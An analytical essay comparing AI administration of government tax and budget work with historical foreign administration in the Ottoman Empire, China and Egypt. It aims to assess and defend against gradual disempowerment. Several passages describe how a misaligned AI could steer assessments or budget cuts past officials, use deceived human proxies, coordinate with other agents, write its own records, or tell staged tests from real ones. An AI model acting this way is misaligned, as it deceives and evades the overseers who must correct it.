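AI agents could do most of the daily work of the council's officials, but the money would stay in the state's own account and nobody would owe the agents anything. In the example, the government would have no assigned 30 and no debt of 20, so if its revenue fell to 60, it could spend all 60 as it liked.

The agents would influence revenue through their estimates of what firms owe. If they report that firms owe 60, the ministry budgets for 60, even if correct assessments would have brought in 75. In the 1870s, anyone who disliked one calculation of the Ottoman debt could publish another, and several people did. Once the tax agency's inspectors have gone, no one is left to produce a competing estimate, and firms with low assessments will not complain. A misaligned AI could therefore have a large effect on a budget without taking any money.

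An AI provider is closer to the creditors' position because the government owes it a fee. Even if the contract gives that fee no priority, a ministry that cannot collect taxes without the provider's agents will pay the provider before it pays for road repairs. If the fee is 5 and revenue falls from 100 to 60, the provider still receives 5. The fee is a much smaller claim than that of the bondholders, who could take no more than the assigned taxes brought in. But its size is a poor measure of the provider's power, because the provider could threaten to stop the collection of every tax.

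The Ottoman arrangement was also easier to observe than AI control of tax assessments would be. The decree listed the taxes, and the council published its accounts because investors would not lend without them. A provider or misaligned AI that steered assessments would have a strong incentive to keep the accounts vague. Governments could demand accounts as detailed as the council's before handing over the administration of any tax.

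### Living on taxes from AI firms

AI could also change a government's position without touching its tax files, by changing who pays. In the rich countries of the OECD, personal income tax and social security contributions bring in about half of all tax revenue, and most of that comes out of wages. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, warn that this income will shrink if AI replaces workers. They use a formula from the economists Korinek and Lockwood for the most that a state could raise from labour, as a share of national income:

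(1 − α) ÷ (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, so workers receive 1 − α, and ε measures how strongly taxable work shrinks when the tax on it rises. With an illustrative ε of 0.5, the ceiling is 46 per cent of national income (0.6 ÷ 1.3) if capital receives 40 per cent of income, and 18 per cent (0.2 ÷ 1.1) if capital receives 80 per cent. Real governments stay well below the ceiling, but one that relied mainly on taxing wages would eventually have to tax something else, and AI is the obvious candidate.

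A state that came to rely on taxes from AI firms instead of wages would be closer to the rentier states that live on oil. A government that lives on wage taxes needs its citizens to work, earn and report their income, which gives it reasons to educate them, keep them healthy and take their objections seriously. When the money comes from elsewhere, those reasons weaken, and the government has more to fear from whoever supplies it. Suppose a state gets half its revenue from ten million workers. No single worker can threaten the budget. If five AI firms paid that half in equal parts instead, each could threaten to take away a tenth of the state's revenue by moving its profits abroad.

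Irwin and colleagues support the point with Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, writing that most citizens there live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which have spent a great deal of oil money on public jobs and subsidies. Their citizens have little say in government, but most are not destitute. The corrected comparison is still useful because it fits the milder future that Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which people live fairly well but decide very little.

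Irwin and colleagues propose a token tax. AI models read and write text in small pieces called tokens, often parts of words, and providers usually bill by the token. The tax would be a percentage of the price, added at the point of sale. The country where the customer uses the model would collect it, even if the model runs on servers elsewhere, so poorer countries without AI firms would get a share of the revenue. Irwin and colleagues want governments to act early, while those governments still depend on citizens enough to want to.

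Because AI firms could misreport how many tokens they use, the proposal would have the cloud companies whose computers run the models check the count. They would first test it from outside the model. If that failed, they would apply a standard rate based on average use, and as a last resort they would inspect the model's inner workings. The cloud company would then tell the government how much tax is due.

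This design is awkward for a country worried about outside control of its revenue, because the companies that count the tokens would often be foreign, and some of them sell AI models themselves. Irwin and colleagues recognise that the cloud company and the AI provider may be the same firm, but say only that the same duties would apply to it. A finance ministry could come to rely on a foreign company's figures for a growing part of its income, as Ottoman ministers relied on the council's figures for the salt tax. The council had an interest in collecting as much as it could, which a company that sells AI models may not have.

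The proposal also exempts AI that one business sells to another, to avoid discouraging investment. But a firm that replaces its clerks with AI agents usually buys them from another business, so it would pay no token tax on them, while a firm that kept its clerks would still pay payroll taxes. The tax would therefore do little to remove the incentive to replace workers, although removing it is one of the main arguments for taxing automation. The exemption has one political advantage, which is that a tax on what consumers buy depends on people having money to spend. The state would therefore keep more of a stake in their prosperity than if its revenue came from the profits of five firms.

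One objection Irwin and colleagues discuss is that the countries where the large AI firms are based could block the tax. Small states would be the least able to resist pressure from those countries, though they have the most to gain from the revenue.

### Claims without a state to enforce them

The comparison with AI control is weakest on enforcement. The Ottoman government had notified the European powers of the decree, and de la Boulinière, a French member of the council, wrote that any violation would justify their immediate intervention. Lawyers and politicians disagreed over whether the decree gave the powers grounds to use force, but the bondholders expected their governments to support them, and the British occupation of Egypt made that expectation credible. The Ottoman government made no formal attempt to leave the arrangement for some forty years, except perhaps during the First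 World War.

The local lenders' arrangement of 1879 lacked that backing, and collecting the Ottoman government's taxes gave the Imperial Ottoman Bank little power over that government. The lenders collected nearly the same taxes, but foreign governments had protested against their contract and would not defend it. Early in 1881 the Ottoman government threatened to cancel the contract unless the bank lent another million liras for military preparations against Greece. Birdal notes that the bank could only threaten to refuse further credit, and that each new loan gave it more to lose. It chose to give up its privileged place and help arrange the international settlement.

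An AI system that ran a tax agency would start in the bank's position, but the government would not even owe it a debt. The system would be harder to replace than the bank, because a government could send its own clerks to collect the salt tax more easily than it could rebuild a tax agency that had lost its inspectors. A government willing to bear a year of disorder could still dismiss the system. For its control to last as long as the council's did, an AI would need someone or something that could hold a claim on its behalf.

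A company can already own property, sue a government over a broken contract and ask its home state for help. An AI provider with enough capital could also buy a government's bonds and become its creditor. These powers serve the provider's owners. A misaligned AI would benefit only if its managers relied on it so heavily that they carried out its plans without recognising them, and they could stop once they found out.

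An AI could also use human proxies, whom it paid or deceived, to open accounts, sign contracts or hold shares for it. The law would treat the proxies as the owners, and the AI could not take them to court if they kept the money. They might also confess or go to prison. Proxies who did not know they were working for an AI would be more reliable, but only until they found out. This arrangement might be enough to hide some money or rent some computers, but it would be a poor way to collect a state's taxes over thirty years, because the proxies would have to come forward publicly in a dispute with the government.

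A legal entity made for AI would remove much of this difficulty. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which could hold property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. Identifiable humans would own it, and AI systems would run it. Current law does not allow this directly. Delaware, for example, requires a company's directors to be human. Under the proposal, the owners would give a digital certificate to an AI manager, which could pass limited powers on to other AI systems. No act would bind the A-corp without the certificate.

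The A-corp is meant to make AI easier to govern. When many copies of several models cooperate on a task, a court may be unable to tell which of them caused harm or for whom they were working. The certificate would identify the human owners behind the act. Arbel and colleagues also expect the A-corp to discipline the AI systems themselves. The systems need money and computing power to pursue any goal, and an A-corp that broke the law would lose some of both in damages. Its managers would therefore share control only with systems whose goals matched their own, and A-corps whose managers chose badly would go bankrupt.

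The same legal powers would give an A-corp what the AI in the tax agency lacks. It could lend to a government, accept a tax as security and sue if the payments stopped. Arbel and colleagues list gradual disempowerment among the objections to their proposal. They would deter bad behaviour with a fine larger than the A-corp's gain, but this works only while the courts and the state can impose the fine without doing the state too much harm. A government that needed the A-corp to collect its taxes might hesitate. The A-corp's place of registration would also matter. A court can freeze the assets of a domestic company, but the Ottoman bondholders kept theirs in London and Paris, and an A-corp could do much the same if a foreign state were willing to protect it.

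## Competent administration and welcomed dependence

An outside administrator with no legal claim to its position can keep it for decades if the government prefers that to doing the work itself. China's Maritime Customs Service did so from the early 1860s to 1895. Foreigners ran it, but it was an office of the Chinese government, and China borrowed little abroad in those years. An AI system that a ministry chooses to adopt is more like this service than like the Ottoman debt administration, which bondholders obtained after a default.

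### How foreigners came to run China's customs

In 1854 rebels held Shanghai and had driven out its customs collectors. Foreign diplomats feared that the treaties China had signed after the Opium War would break down if nobody collected the duties, so foreign inspectors temporarily took over the job. Horowitz's *The Chinese Maritime Customs Service, 1854–1949* describes how the arrangement became permanent. Local officials approved of the results and kept the inspectors after the rebellion collapsed. The system spread to Canton while British and French forces held that city. In 1861 the Qing dynasty created a foreign office, the Zongli Yamen, which took on the service and its first inspector general, Horatio Nelson Lay, a former British consular official.

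With the Yamen's approval, Lay bought a flotilla of steam gunboats for the war against the Taiping rebels. When he returned to China, officials learned that its British commander had agreed in writing to take orders only from Lay. Lay also demanded rank and power within the government and threatened to take over the collection of duties. After a short discussion with foreign diplomats, the Yamen dismissed him in 1863, and the ships went back to Britain.

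Lay's deputy, Robert Hart, from the north of Ireland, ran the Chinese Customs until he went on leave in 1908. In 1864 he told his staff that the Customs was "a Chinese, and not a foreign Service" and that they must avoid offending Chinese people and officials. Within two years of his appointment, the Yamen's ministers asked him to move his headquarters permanently to Beijing, a privilege Lay had demanded but never got.

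Hart deferred to the court but had almost unlimited authority over his own staff. He alone reported to the Yamen, and he decided every promotion and transfer, several of them in favour of his relatives. Most of his officers were British, but he also recruited other nationalities so that the service would not look like a British agency. Brunero (2006), in *Britain's Imperial Cornerstone in China*, nevertheless ties it closely to British interests.

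### What the Qing court got

The service's great strength was its division of labour. Its inspectors assessed the duty on each foreign cargo, the merchant paid it to a Chinese customs bank, and the inspectors reported their assessments to Beijing. If they assessed 100 in a port and the bank passed on only 90, the court could see how much was missing and where. The foreigners did not hold the duties on foreign trade themselves until 1911.

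According to van de Ven's *Breaking with the Past* (2014), the customs service delivered, over its lifetime, one-third to one-half of all the revenue that China's central authorities collected. The share is high partly because Beijing had a weaker hold on its other taxes. Customs money paid for much of the dynasty's military and industrial modernisation. It also secured a few modest foreign loans, including one for the campaign to reconquer Xinjiang in the far west.

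The service went on to look after harbours, build lighthouses, survey the coast and publish trade statistics along with medical and weather reports. It also developed a postal service and oversaw a college that trained Chinese diplomats. Its officers accompanied a Chinese mission that investigated the traffic in Chinese labourers to Peru and Cuba, and Hart helped to settle several diplomatic crises. By 1900 about 20,000 people worked for it. Wu explains in *Review of Old Chinese Maritime Customs Publications* that the court handed over most maritime taxes because its own officials were inefficient.

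Officials at court had good reasons to value Hart. Few Chinese at the time knew Western languages or customs well, and he supplied people who did. His reports also showed Beijing how much money was due from the ports, which made it harder for its own officials there to keep some back. A finance ministry today might likewise welcome AI agents as a way to watch its regional offices.

### Results, skills and exit costs

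When agents serve a government well, the work may improve, the government may lose the ability to do it, and the cost of leaving may rise. These effects are easy to confuse. Suppose the agents in the tax agency example collect 100 a year and human inspectors would have collected 90. If the inspectors are still there, the government is free to drop the agents, though it would lose the better service and 10 a year.

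If the inspectors have gone, the agency has to hire and train new ones. Revenue might be 50, 60, 70 and 80 over the next four years before it recovers to 90. The total shortfall against 90 is 100, about a full year's revenue. Exit cost can also rise without any loss of skill. If the government has promised its lenders that the agents will stay, or if pensions run on the same system, leaving will be expensive even if all the inspectors are still employed.

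In China, the evidence for better results is fairly strong, because Beijing could compare assessments with payments. The foreigners' contribution to the improvement is less clear, since growing trade would have raised revenue under any competent collector. The service's last years also suggest that pay mattered more than nationality. In the late 1940s an American still led the service, which had long been known for honesty, but inflation had left its staff badly underpaid and it faced allegations of corruption.

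The evidence for lost skill is much weaker. China had few officials in the 1860s who could have run such a service, so it had little skill to lose. A defender of the foreigners could add that they taught a good deal, including modern statistics and, at their college, diplomacy. But Hart kept Chinese staff out of the managerial grades, and after forty years Qing officials were complaining about it. His successor, Francis Aglen, also chose not to promote Chinese staff to positions of authority. Horowitz thinks Hart could plausibly blame a shortage of qualified candidates in the 1860s and 1870s, but that this excuse was false by the 1910s, when China had the skill and the service declined to use it.

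The Ottoman debt administration had a similar hierarchy. It employed about 5,000 officials and later 9,000, of whom roughly 88 to 94 per cent were Ottoman Muslims on stable salaries. Europeans and Ottoman Christians held most of the senior posts, so thousands of local people learned routine tax work but few learned to run the organisation. In the crises of 1895–99 and 1907–8 the administration mistrusted its Muslim employees and hired a disproportionate number of Europeans and non-Muslims. The historian Donald Quataert argues that this discrimination sharpened the tensions between the empire's religious communities.

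Once Chinese officers got senior posts, they proved able to do the work. Frederick Maze, Hart's nephew, became inspector general in 1929 and, under pressure from the new Nationalist government, promoted qualified Chinese staff. By the late 1940s Ding Guitang, the deputy inspector general, was arguably more important than his American chief. Chinese officers succeeded the last foreign head in 1950.

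Giving up the foreign-run customs service became much harder for China only after 1895, mainly because of debt. After losing a war to Japan, and again after the Boxer Rebellion of 1900, China had to borrow heavily to pay indemnities, and it pledged customs revenue as security. The British minister obtained a promise that the next inspector general would be a Briton. During the revolution of 1911, Aglen agreed with foreign representatives that the service would collect and hold the duties and pay the lenders from them. The service's competence contributed indirectly, since lenders had more reason to accept customs revenue as security when the assessments were reliable.

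Chinese governments kept some power over the customs service. In 1906 the court moved it from the foreign ministry to a new revenue bureau, despite protests from foreign diplomats. The Beijing government fired Aglen in 1927, but another Briton replaced him, as Hart had replaced Lay. Even after China regained control of its tariffs at the end of the 1920s, it kept a foreign inspector general for another twenty years. The history therefore supports a limited version of the claim that good administrators become hard to dismiss, because good work gave Chinese governments a reason to keep the service, but foreign debt made it dangerous to abolish.

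### How reliance on AI could grow

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how dependence on AI could build up without anyone intending it. As in gradual disempowerment, competition pushes companies to adopt AI. AI-managed operations then move faster than people can follow, so keeping up requires more AI. The systems begin with emails and office tasks and later run departments and supply chains. In the end, essential infrastructure and markets would collapse without AI, and people would have lost the skills to take charge again. The paper calls this "irreversible entanglement" and compares it to a power grid, which nobody can shut off without immense harm.

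They argue for this sequence without offering data, and "irreversible" is too strong for a government's relationship with any one administrator. A country that cannot do without electricity can still replace the company that runs its grid. Similarly, a government that cannot do without AI might still be able to replace a particular AI system, which would limit the provider's power over the government. The danger is greater if the available replacements have the same faults, or if nobody at the ministry can tell whether a replacement is any better.

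That second condition depends on human skill, which AI could damage more than Hart's service did. Knowledge that was scarce in China in the 1860s had spread well beyond the Customs by the 1910s. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) explores the opposite outcome, a loss of human skill, which it treats as unlikely but catastrophic. Carvalho notes that most discussions measure AI against a fixed level of human ability, but competition from AI may lead people to put less effort into learning and leave them with fewer successful people to learn from. If tax inspection stops being a sensible career, a ministry that wants human inspectors again may find none to hire.

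Some early evidence of skill loss comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, studied colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced AI to help spot growths. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28 per cent of patients before the introduction and 22 per cent in the three months after it. The researchers did not assign patients at random, so a change in patients or workload may explain part of the drop.

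Anthropic researchers Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a randomised experiment, reported in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, in which they asked 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library, half of them with an AI assistant. The AI group averaged 50 per cent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for the others, and was not significantly faster. Programmers who asked the assistant for explanations learned more than those who let it write the code.

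The experiment covered only one session with a software library, which is far shorter than a career, but it bears directly on the tax agency because the current inspectors could retire with their skills intact while recruits who had always worked beside the agents never acquired them. The agency would not notice the gap until it needed someone to check a large firm's accounts by hand.

### Why satisfied users are a poor test

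Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for a more personal loss of control in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They define an AI assistant as disempowering to the extent that it leads people to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that are not truly their own, or act against their values. Sharma and McCain were working at Anthropic when they did the study.

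A transcript seldom shows what someone really values, so the study mostly measured the potential for these harms. One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and another graded the rest from "none" to "severe". More than 95 per cent of its grades on a test set were within one step of a human's, which is a loose standard on a four-step scale.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, where Claude confirmed a delusion or made up information, occurred in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe cases of users handing over their moral judgements or their decisions were rarer, but each kind occurred in more than one in 10,000 conversations. When the researchers counted moderate cases as well, about 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle showed some potential for harm, compared with less than 1 per cent of those on software development. They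 found signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief in 0.048 per cent of conversations, and had acted against their own values in 0.018 per cent. Both figures are probably too low, because many people never tell the assistant what happened.

The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received more approval than average. Approval was well below average when users had acted on the advice against their own values, often with signs of regret. It was above average when users had come to believe something false, presumably because they had not found out it was false. People who rate conversations are not a random sample, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different answer.

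Consumer chats are also a poor guide to what happens in a ministry, and the low figure for software suggests that technical work carries less of this risk. The study does not measure skill loss either. Sharma and colleagues argue that losing a skill disempowers people only if they need it to see the world accurately or to act on their values. By this test, forgetting how to navigate by the stars does not disempower someone who has GPS. An inspector's skill does matter, because without it the ministry cannot tell whether an assessment is right. The ratings are a further reason for governments to be cautious, since a minister who is pleased with an AI adviser may not know what it got wrong.

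### What would make an AI administrator open to judgment

Qing officials liked Hart, but they did not have to simply trust him. They could compare his inspectors' figures with the banks' receipts, and their dismissal of Lay had shown that they could remove an inspector general. A ministry could set up a similar check by having separate AI agents assess taxes and record payments. This check would be weaker than the Qing one if the agents came from the same provider and shared a fault. The agents might also find a way to coordinate, as OpenAI's agents did before the attack on Hugging Face.

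Someone other than the administrator should also keep the records. Maze liked to present his uncle as a great friend of China, and he carefully pruned his own archives to fit that picture. AI agents write much of the record of their own work, so the agency would need to keep the firms' documents and the bank's payment data on computers that the agents cannot access.

Even an audit that finds honest accounts in a quiet year does not show whom an administrator will obey in a crisis. After the revolution of 1911 the service went on assessing duties, but Aglen wrote that it rested "in the last resort not on the Government but on the foreign powers". When Japan invaded in 1937, Maze kept the customs houses running in occupied territory. He ignored orders to move his headquarters to the wartime capital, and he appointed a Japanese commissioner in Shanghai when Japan demanded it. Horowitz acknowledges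 that he had reasons, including a wish to protect his staff and keep the bondholders paid.

Governments could test AI agents for such behaviour far more thoroughly than the Qing court could test Hart. Engineers can put copies of a model through thousands of staged emergencies, including ones where an official announces that the agency will replace it. The results are less informative if the model can tell a staged emergency from a real one. A foreign ministry would also need its provider's permission to run many of these tests.

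The government must also be able to dismiss the agents in practice, so the agency has to keep doing some of the work itself. Suppose human inspectors handled a random tenth of the files. On the earlier figures, they would collect 9 where the agents would have collected 10, so the policy would cost the treasury 1 a year plus the inspectors' wages. In return, the government would have a check on the agents, and people who could train others if it decided to stop using them. A finance minister short of money would see only a small office that collects less than the agents do, and each year without problems would strengthen the case for closing it.

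## Formal authority without real control

In 1863 the Qing court dismissed a foreign inspector general who had overreached, but Egyptian ministers could not dismiss the British advisers who worked beside them after British troops occupied Egypt in 1882. Egypt's government still looked much as it had before the occupation. A khedive reigned, Egyptian ministers signed the orders, and until 1914 the country was legally an autonomous province of the Ottoman Empire. Historians often call this arrangement a veiled protectorate.

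### Advice that ministers had to take

After the invasion, the British government sent Lord Dufferin to Cairo, and in February 1883 he reported on how to reorganise the Egyptian government. According to the history *Europe and Africa*, he left every public post to Egyptians but placed European advisers in each branch of the administration. The advisers had no legal standing and answered to the British consul-general, who was officially one of several foreign diplomats. Sir Evelyn Baring, later Lord Cromer, held that post from 1883 to 1907. He had helped to supervise Egypt's finances for its foreign creditors in the late 1870s.

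Dufferin wanted the advisers to offer "sympathetic advice and assistance", which left open what would happen if a minister declined it. Britain settled this within a year, over the Sudan. Egypt ruled the Sudan but was losing it to a revolt, and in November 1883 the rebels destroyed an Egyptian army under a British officer, General Hicks. Britain wanted Egypt to withdraw, and the Egyptian ministry refused. On 4 January 1884 Lord Granville, the Foreign Secretary, set out what historians call the Granville doctrine. On important questions, where the administration and safety of Egypt were at stake, ministers and provincial governors would have to follow the policy Britain recommended or leave office. The ministry resigned three days later, and a new one under Nubar Pasha agreed to the withdrawal. The Spectator, a London weekly, reported in February that the British government had felt at liberty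 to insist on a ministry in Cairo that would consent to the evacuation.

According to Hansard, the record of Parliament's debates, Granville later told the House of Lords that Britain was not trying to administer Egypt from London, but that its military occupation gave it the right to advise on all important questions and "to expect that that advice should be followed". Hansard (1903) records that when a member of the Commons asked whether the policy of 1884 still stood, the Foreign Office minister Lord Cranborne replied that nothing had changed.

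The doctrine covered only important questions, but Britain decided which questions were important, and the advisers were also involved in the others. In April 1884 Nubar, the prime minister, resigned, complaining that a British official, Clifford Lloyd, had left him powerless. The Spectator's *News of the Week* reported that he would not be responsible for acts nobody had consulted him about. An Egyptian prime minister who objected to an official in his own government had to take the matter to the British, and Baring settled this quarrel.

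Keeping Egypt's government formally in place suited Britain in several ways. Prime Minister William Gladstone's cabinet would not have agreed to direct rule. Granville admitted that the other European powers had an interest in Egypt, and annexation would have provoked them and the Ottoman sultan. Egyptian ministers also drew some of the anger at foreign control. The Spectator reported that people in Cairo generally believed Nubar could no longer bear being hated for deferring to foreigners. The arrangement also let the khedive keep his throne, and ministers keep their posts and some say over lesser matters.

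Britain wanted Egyptians in office, so ministers could embarrass it by resigning. Two did so at the end of 1918, four years after Britain had declared an open protectorate. The Foreign Secretary, Arthur Balfour, wrote in a telegram of 1 January 1919 that he was willing to ease their return but found it hard to do so without seeming to give way (Qatar Digital Library, *Correspondence with A J Balfour, Sir R Wingate, Lord Allenby, Lord Milner*, 1919).

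### Telling influence from control

British ministers described their part in Egypt as advice, but the garrison and a written rule are evidence of control. Britain had neither in Argentina, and historians have argued for decades about whether it controlled anything there.

*Informal Empire in Argentina* (Hopkins, 1994) summarises and answers a 1992 article by Andrew Thompson. To judge whether Britain had an informal empire in Argentina, Thompson asked how much indirect power Britain exercised, how the two countries shared the gains from trade and investment, and whether Argentina's landowning elite served Britain or itself. He concluded that Britain had no informal empire there because it had no monopoly of Argentina's trade or finance, its influence on policy was limited, both countries gained, and the elite pursued its own interests.

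Hopkins objects to each measure. He argues that a list of things Britain failed to control means little unless we know what Britain wanted. If it mainly wanted safe investments and punctual interest, it lost little when American firms moved into Argentine meat-packing in 1907, since new export earnings helped Argentina pay its debts. Shared gains prove nothing either way, because both sides can profit from an unequal relationship. Gallagher and Robinson also never claimed that local elites were dupes. Informal empire worked through people whose interests already matched Britain's.

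His alternative starts from sovereignty, which he defines as control over the constitution, law, foreign policy and defence, education and information, and economic development. He defines imperialism as the use of power to reduce that control. Following the political economist Susan Strange, he separates relational power, which decides who does better in a particular bargain, from structural power, which sets the terms on which everyone bargains. Britain's structural power in Argentina lay in credit. Trade between the two countries was also lopsided. In 1913 Britain accounted for about 28 per cent of Argentina's foreign trade, while Argentina accounted for less than 5 per cent of Britain's.

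Hopkins's main evidence is the crisis of 1890, when Argentina struggled to service its foreign debt and Barings, the London bank of Sir Evelyn's family, nearly failed. After a settlement in 1893, Argentina resumed full interest payments in 1897, a year early, and returned to the gold standard in 1899. It also sold state railways to foreign companies, most of them British. Hopkins concludes that Britain practised informal imperialism in Argentina, at least in finance. He thinks historians need to study foreign policy, defence and education as closely as finance before deciding whether this amounted to an informal empire.

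Hopkins is persuasive about gains and elites, but structural power is hard to test. An Argentine government that returned to gold because it had no choice would have behaved exactly like one that wanted cheap loans and thought gold a fair price for them. The difference would show only if the government had wanted something else. So a test of control has to ask what a government could do when it disagreed. On the matters that the outside party cares about, could it:

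1. set the goal;
2. refuse a recommendation, so that the policy stops;
3. reverse a decision after seeing its results;
4. dismiss the administrator?

A power counts only if the government could use it without intolerable consequences. A government with all four powers is taking advice, even if it accepts every recommendation. A government that has lost all four in some field no longer controls that field, even if it keeps legal authority over it. Many real cases fall in between.

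Argentina was much freer than Egypt by this test. It had no British garrison or resident adviser, and its governments could have refused the creditors' terms. They would have lost access to new loans, however, and after they failed to raise money in the United States in 1892, they had nowhere else to borrow.

### Egyptian ministers and a ministry with AI agents

Suppose the finance ministry in the country with the AI tax agents also uses agents to draft its annual budget. The minister gives them a deficit limit and a few priorities. Officials review the draft, the minister approves it, and parliament votes.

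| Power | Egyptian ministers after 1884 | A ministry with AI-drafted budgets |
|---|---|---|
| Set the goal | Only where Britain did not care about the result | Yes, but a few targets leave thousands of choices to the agents |
| Refuse a recommendation | They could resign, and their successors would carry out the policy | Yes, for any line that officials notice and understand |
| Reverse a decision | No; London decided on the withdrawal from the Sudan and on its reconquest from 1896 | Yes, in the next budget, although some cuts are hard to undo |
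| Dismiss the administrator | No; the advisers answered to the consul-general | Yes, if enough officials can still draft a budget on time |

Unlike the Egyptian ministers of 1884, who knew what they objected to but could not stop it, the finance minister could reject anything in the draft budget but may not know what to object to. Suppose the draft cuts 50 million from rural clinics and the minister refuses. The deficit limit still applies, so the agents find the 50 million elsewhere, perhaps by trimming two hundred smaller lines. Because the agents choose where the cut goes after each refusal, a misaligned AI could keep moving it until it reached a place where nobody looked.

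Egypt is also an imperfect model because the British had an army there. An occupied country is under formal empire, even if it keeps its khedive and ministers, and Britain could not have enforced the doctrine of 1884 without its troops. The agents have no such force. If the ministry loses its powers, it will be because using them has become too expensive or because nobody can tell when to use them.

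Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) make a similar distinction in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, which analyses how AI might lead to extinction, the collapse of civilisation or a permanent loss of human influence, and which safeguards would have to fail along the way. One of the routes they consider resembles gradual disempowerment and ends with humans keeping formal authority after losing effective influence.

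Sienicki and Sienicki add that delegation alone is not a loss of control. People can have "meaningful agency" without supervising every action or understanding every component, but they need the practical ability, through suitable institutions, to shape the important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangement. These abilities match the four powers fairly closely. A minister who never reads most budget lines may therefore still be in control, as ministers were when human officials drafted the budget. Sienicki and Sienicki also argue that dependence, or even a period without control, does not show that control is permanently lost. Their paper is a conceptual analysis without measurements, so it does not establish how much understanding a ministry needs.

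### Approval without the ability to check

The closest evidence comes from software companies, where AI now writes much of the code and people approve it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their output with AI within a year. Output was measured by the number of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they take effect. The study followed 802 developers and about 196,000 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

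The company reached its target in the tenth month. By then AI was writing about 90 per cent of pull requests. The number of pull requests had roughly tripled since early 2025 while the number of reviewers had grown by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share on which a human reviewer commented fell from 39 to 21 per cent. The share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved twice as many without comment.

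The work did not obviously get worse. Engineers withdrew a slightly smaller share of changes after approval than before, and AI-written changes were not followed by an unusual number of bug fixes. A silent approval may simply mean the code was good. He and colleagues caution that these measures miss slower damage, such as code that becomes hard to maintain. The measures are also a poor guide to misaligned AI, because engineers withdraw changes when they notice faults, and an agent with its own aims would try to introduce faults they would miss. The company also adopted the tools unusually eagerly and did not limit spending on them, so the shifts it saw may be larger than at most firms.

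Other developers describe the same strain. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports fatigue and shallow or skipped reviews, and its survey found that developers who used AI reviewers had no less trouble keeping up than those who did not. One company, StrongDM, tells its agents that humans must not review the code.

More time to read would help reviewers only if they could tell good work from bad. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants received AI advice that was right 75 per cent of the time. They overrode it in 30.5 per cent of trials, rejecting about 39 per cent of the wrong advice and 28 per cent of the right advice. They were therefore right at most 64 per cent of the time, less often than if they had followed all the advice. Changing how the system presented its advice altered how often people followed it but did not make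 them better at catching its errors. Telling a minister to refuse more often would likewise do little good if the minister could not tell which advice was wrong.

People can learn when to distrust an adviser if they find out how its advice turned out. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed reasoning questions with an AI that the researchers had told to argue for the right or the wrong answer. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they went on to trust an always-wrong AI 21 per cent of the time and an always-right AI 67 per cent of the time. Without that feedback, the always-wrong AI persuaded them 48 per cent of the time and the always-right AI 38 per cent. A ministry gets feedback on its budget years later, if at all, and nobody sees the results of the budget it did not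 adopt.

AI advice may also stop people from noticing that they do not know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people, using questions about small visual details in films that the AI almost always got wrong. Participants could always decline to answer. In one experiment, they declined 44 per cent of the questions without AI and 3 per cent when they could consult it. In another, access to AI cut the share of correct answers from 28 to 10 per cent and more than doubled people's confidence. When people earned ten cents for each right answer and lost ten for each wrong one, they consulted the AI less, but those with access to it still got only 17 per cent right, about half as many as people who faced the same stakes without AI.

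The experiments suggest that a minister's confidence in a draft is weak evidence that anyone has understood it. They cannot show how often officials would make mistakes, because budget officials know far more about health spending than these participants knew about film costumes, and the researchers chose questions the AI would get wrong.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes a more direct check for AI laboratories. Independent auditors would choose a piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If those people could not explain it, the work would stop until they could. A state auditor could do the same with fifty lines of the budget, chosen after officials had approved them. This would test whether the officials were able to refuse a line, because they have no good basis for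 rejecting one they cannot explain. The audit would need consequences, since a ministry under a deadline would otherwise record the failure and proceed anyway.

### What the forms are still worth

Approval without comprehension still has legal force, so Bodkin and colleagues go too far in calling it "meaningless". A minister who does not understand a budget can still legally refuse to sign it, and banks, courts and the civil service will act on his decision. The agents have no authority of their own, so Parliament could take the work away from them with an ordinary law, whereas people under open foreign rule usually need a rebellion or a treaty to end it.

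Egypt gives some support to the view that keeping formal institutions, even ones with little real power, makes it easier to regain control. Britain had to keep finding Egyptians to sign its policies, and each resignation caused it trouble. When Britain recognised Egypt's independence in 1922, with reservations, the country already had a monarch, ministries and a civil service to take over the powers it got back (*How debtor states regained control*). On this view, the milder future that Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which elections and parliaments survive, would be easier to escape than it looks.

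Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, argues the opposite, that people in such a future would lose the skill they need to take decisions back from AI systems. In Sahoo's simulation, human capacity falls past the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 if people have formal ways to contest decisions. These figures come from Sahoo's own equations, not from the record of any government, so they have little value as forecasts.

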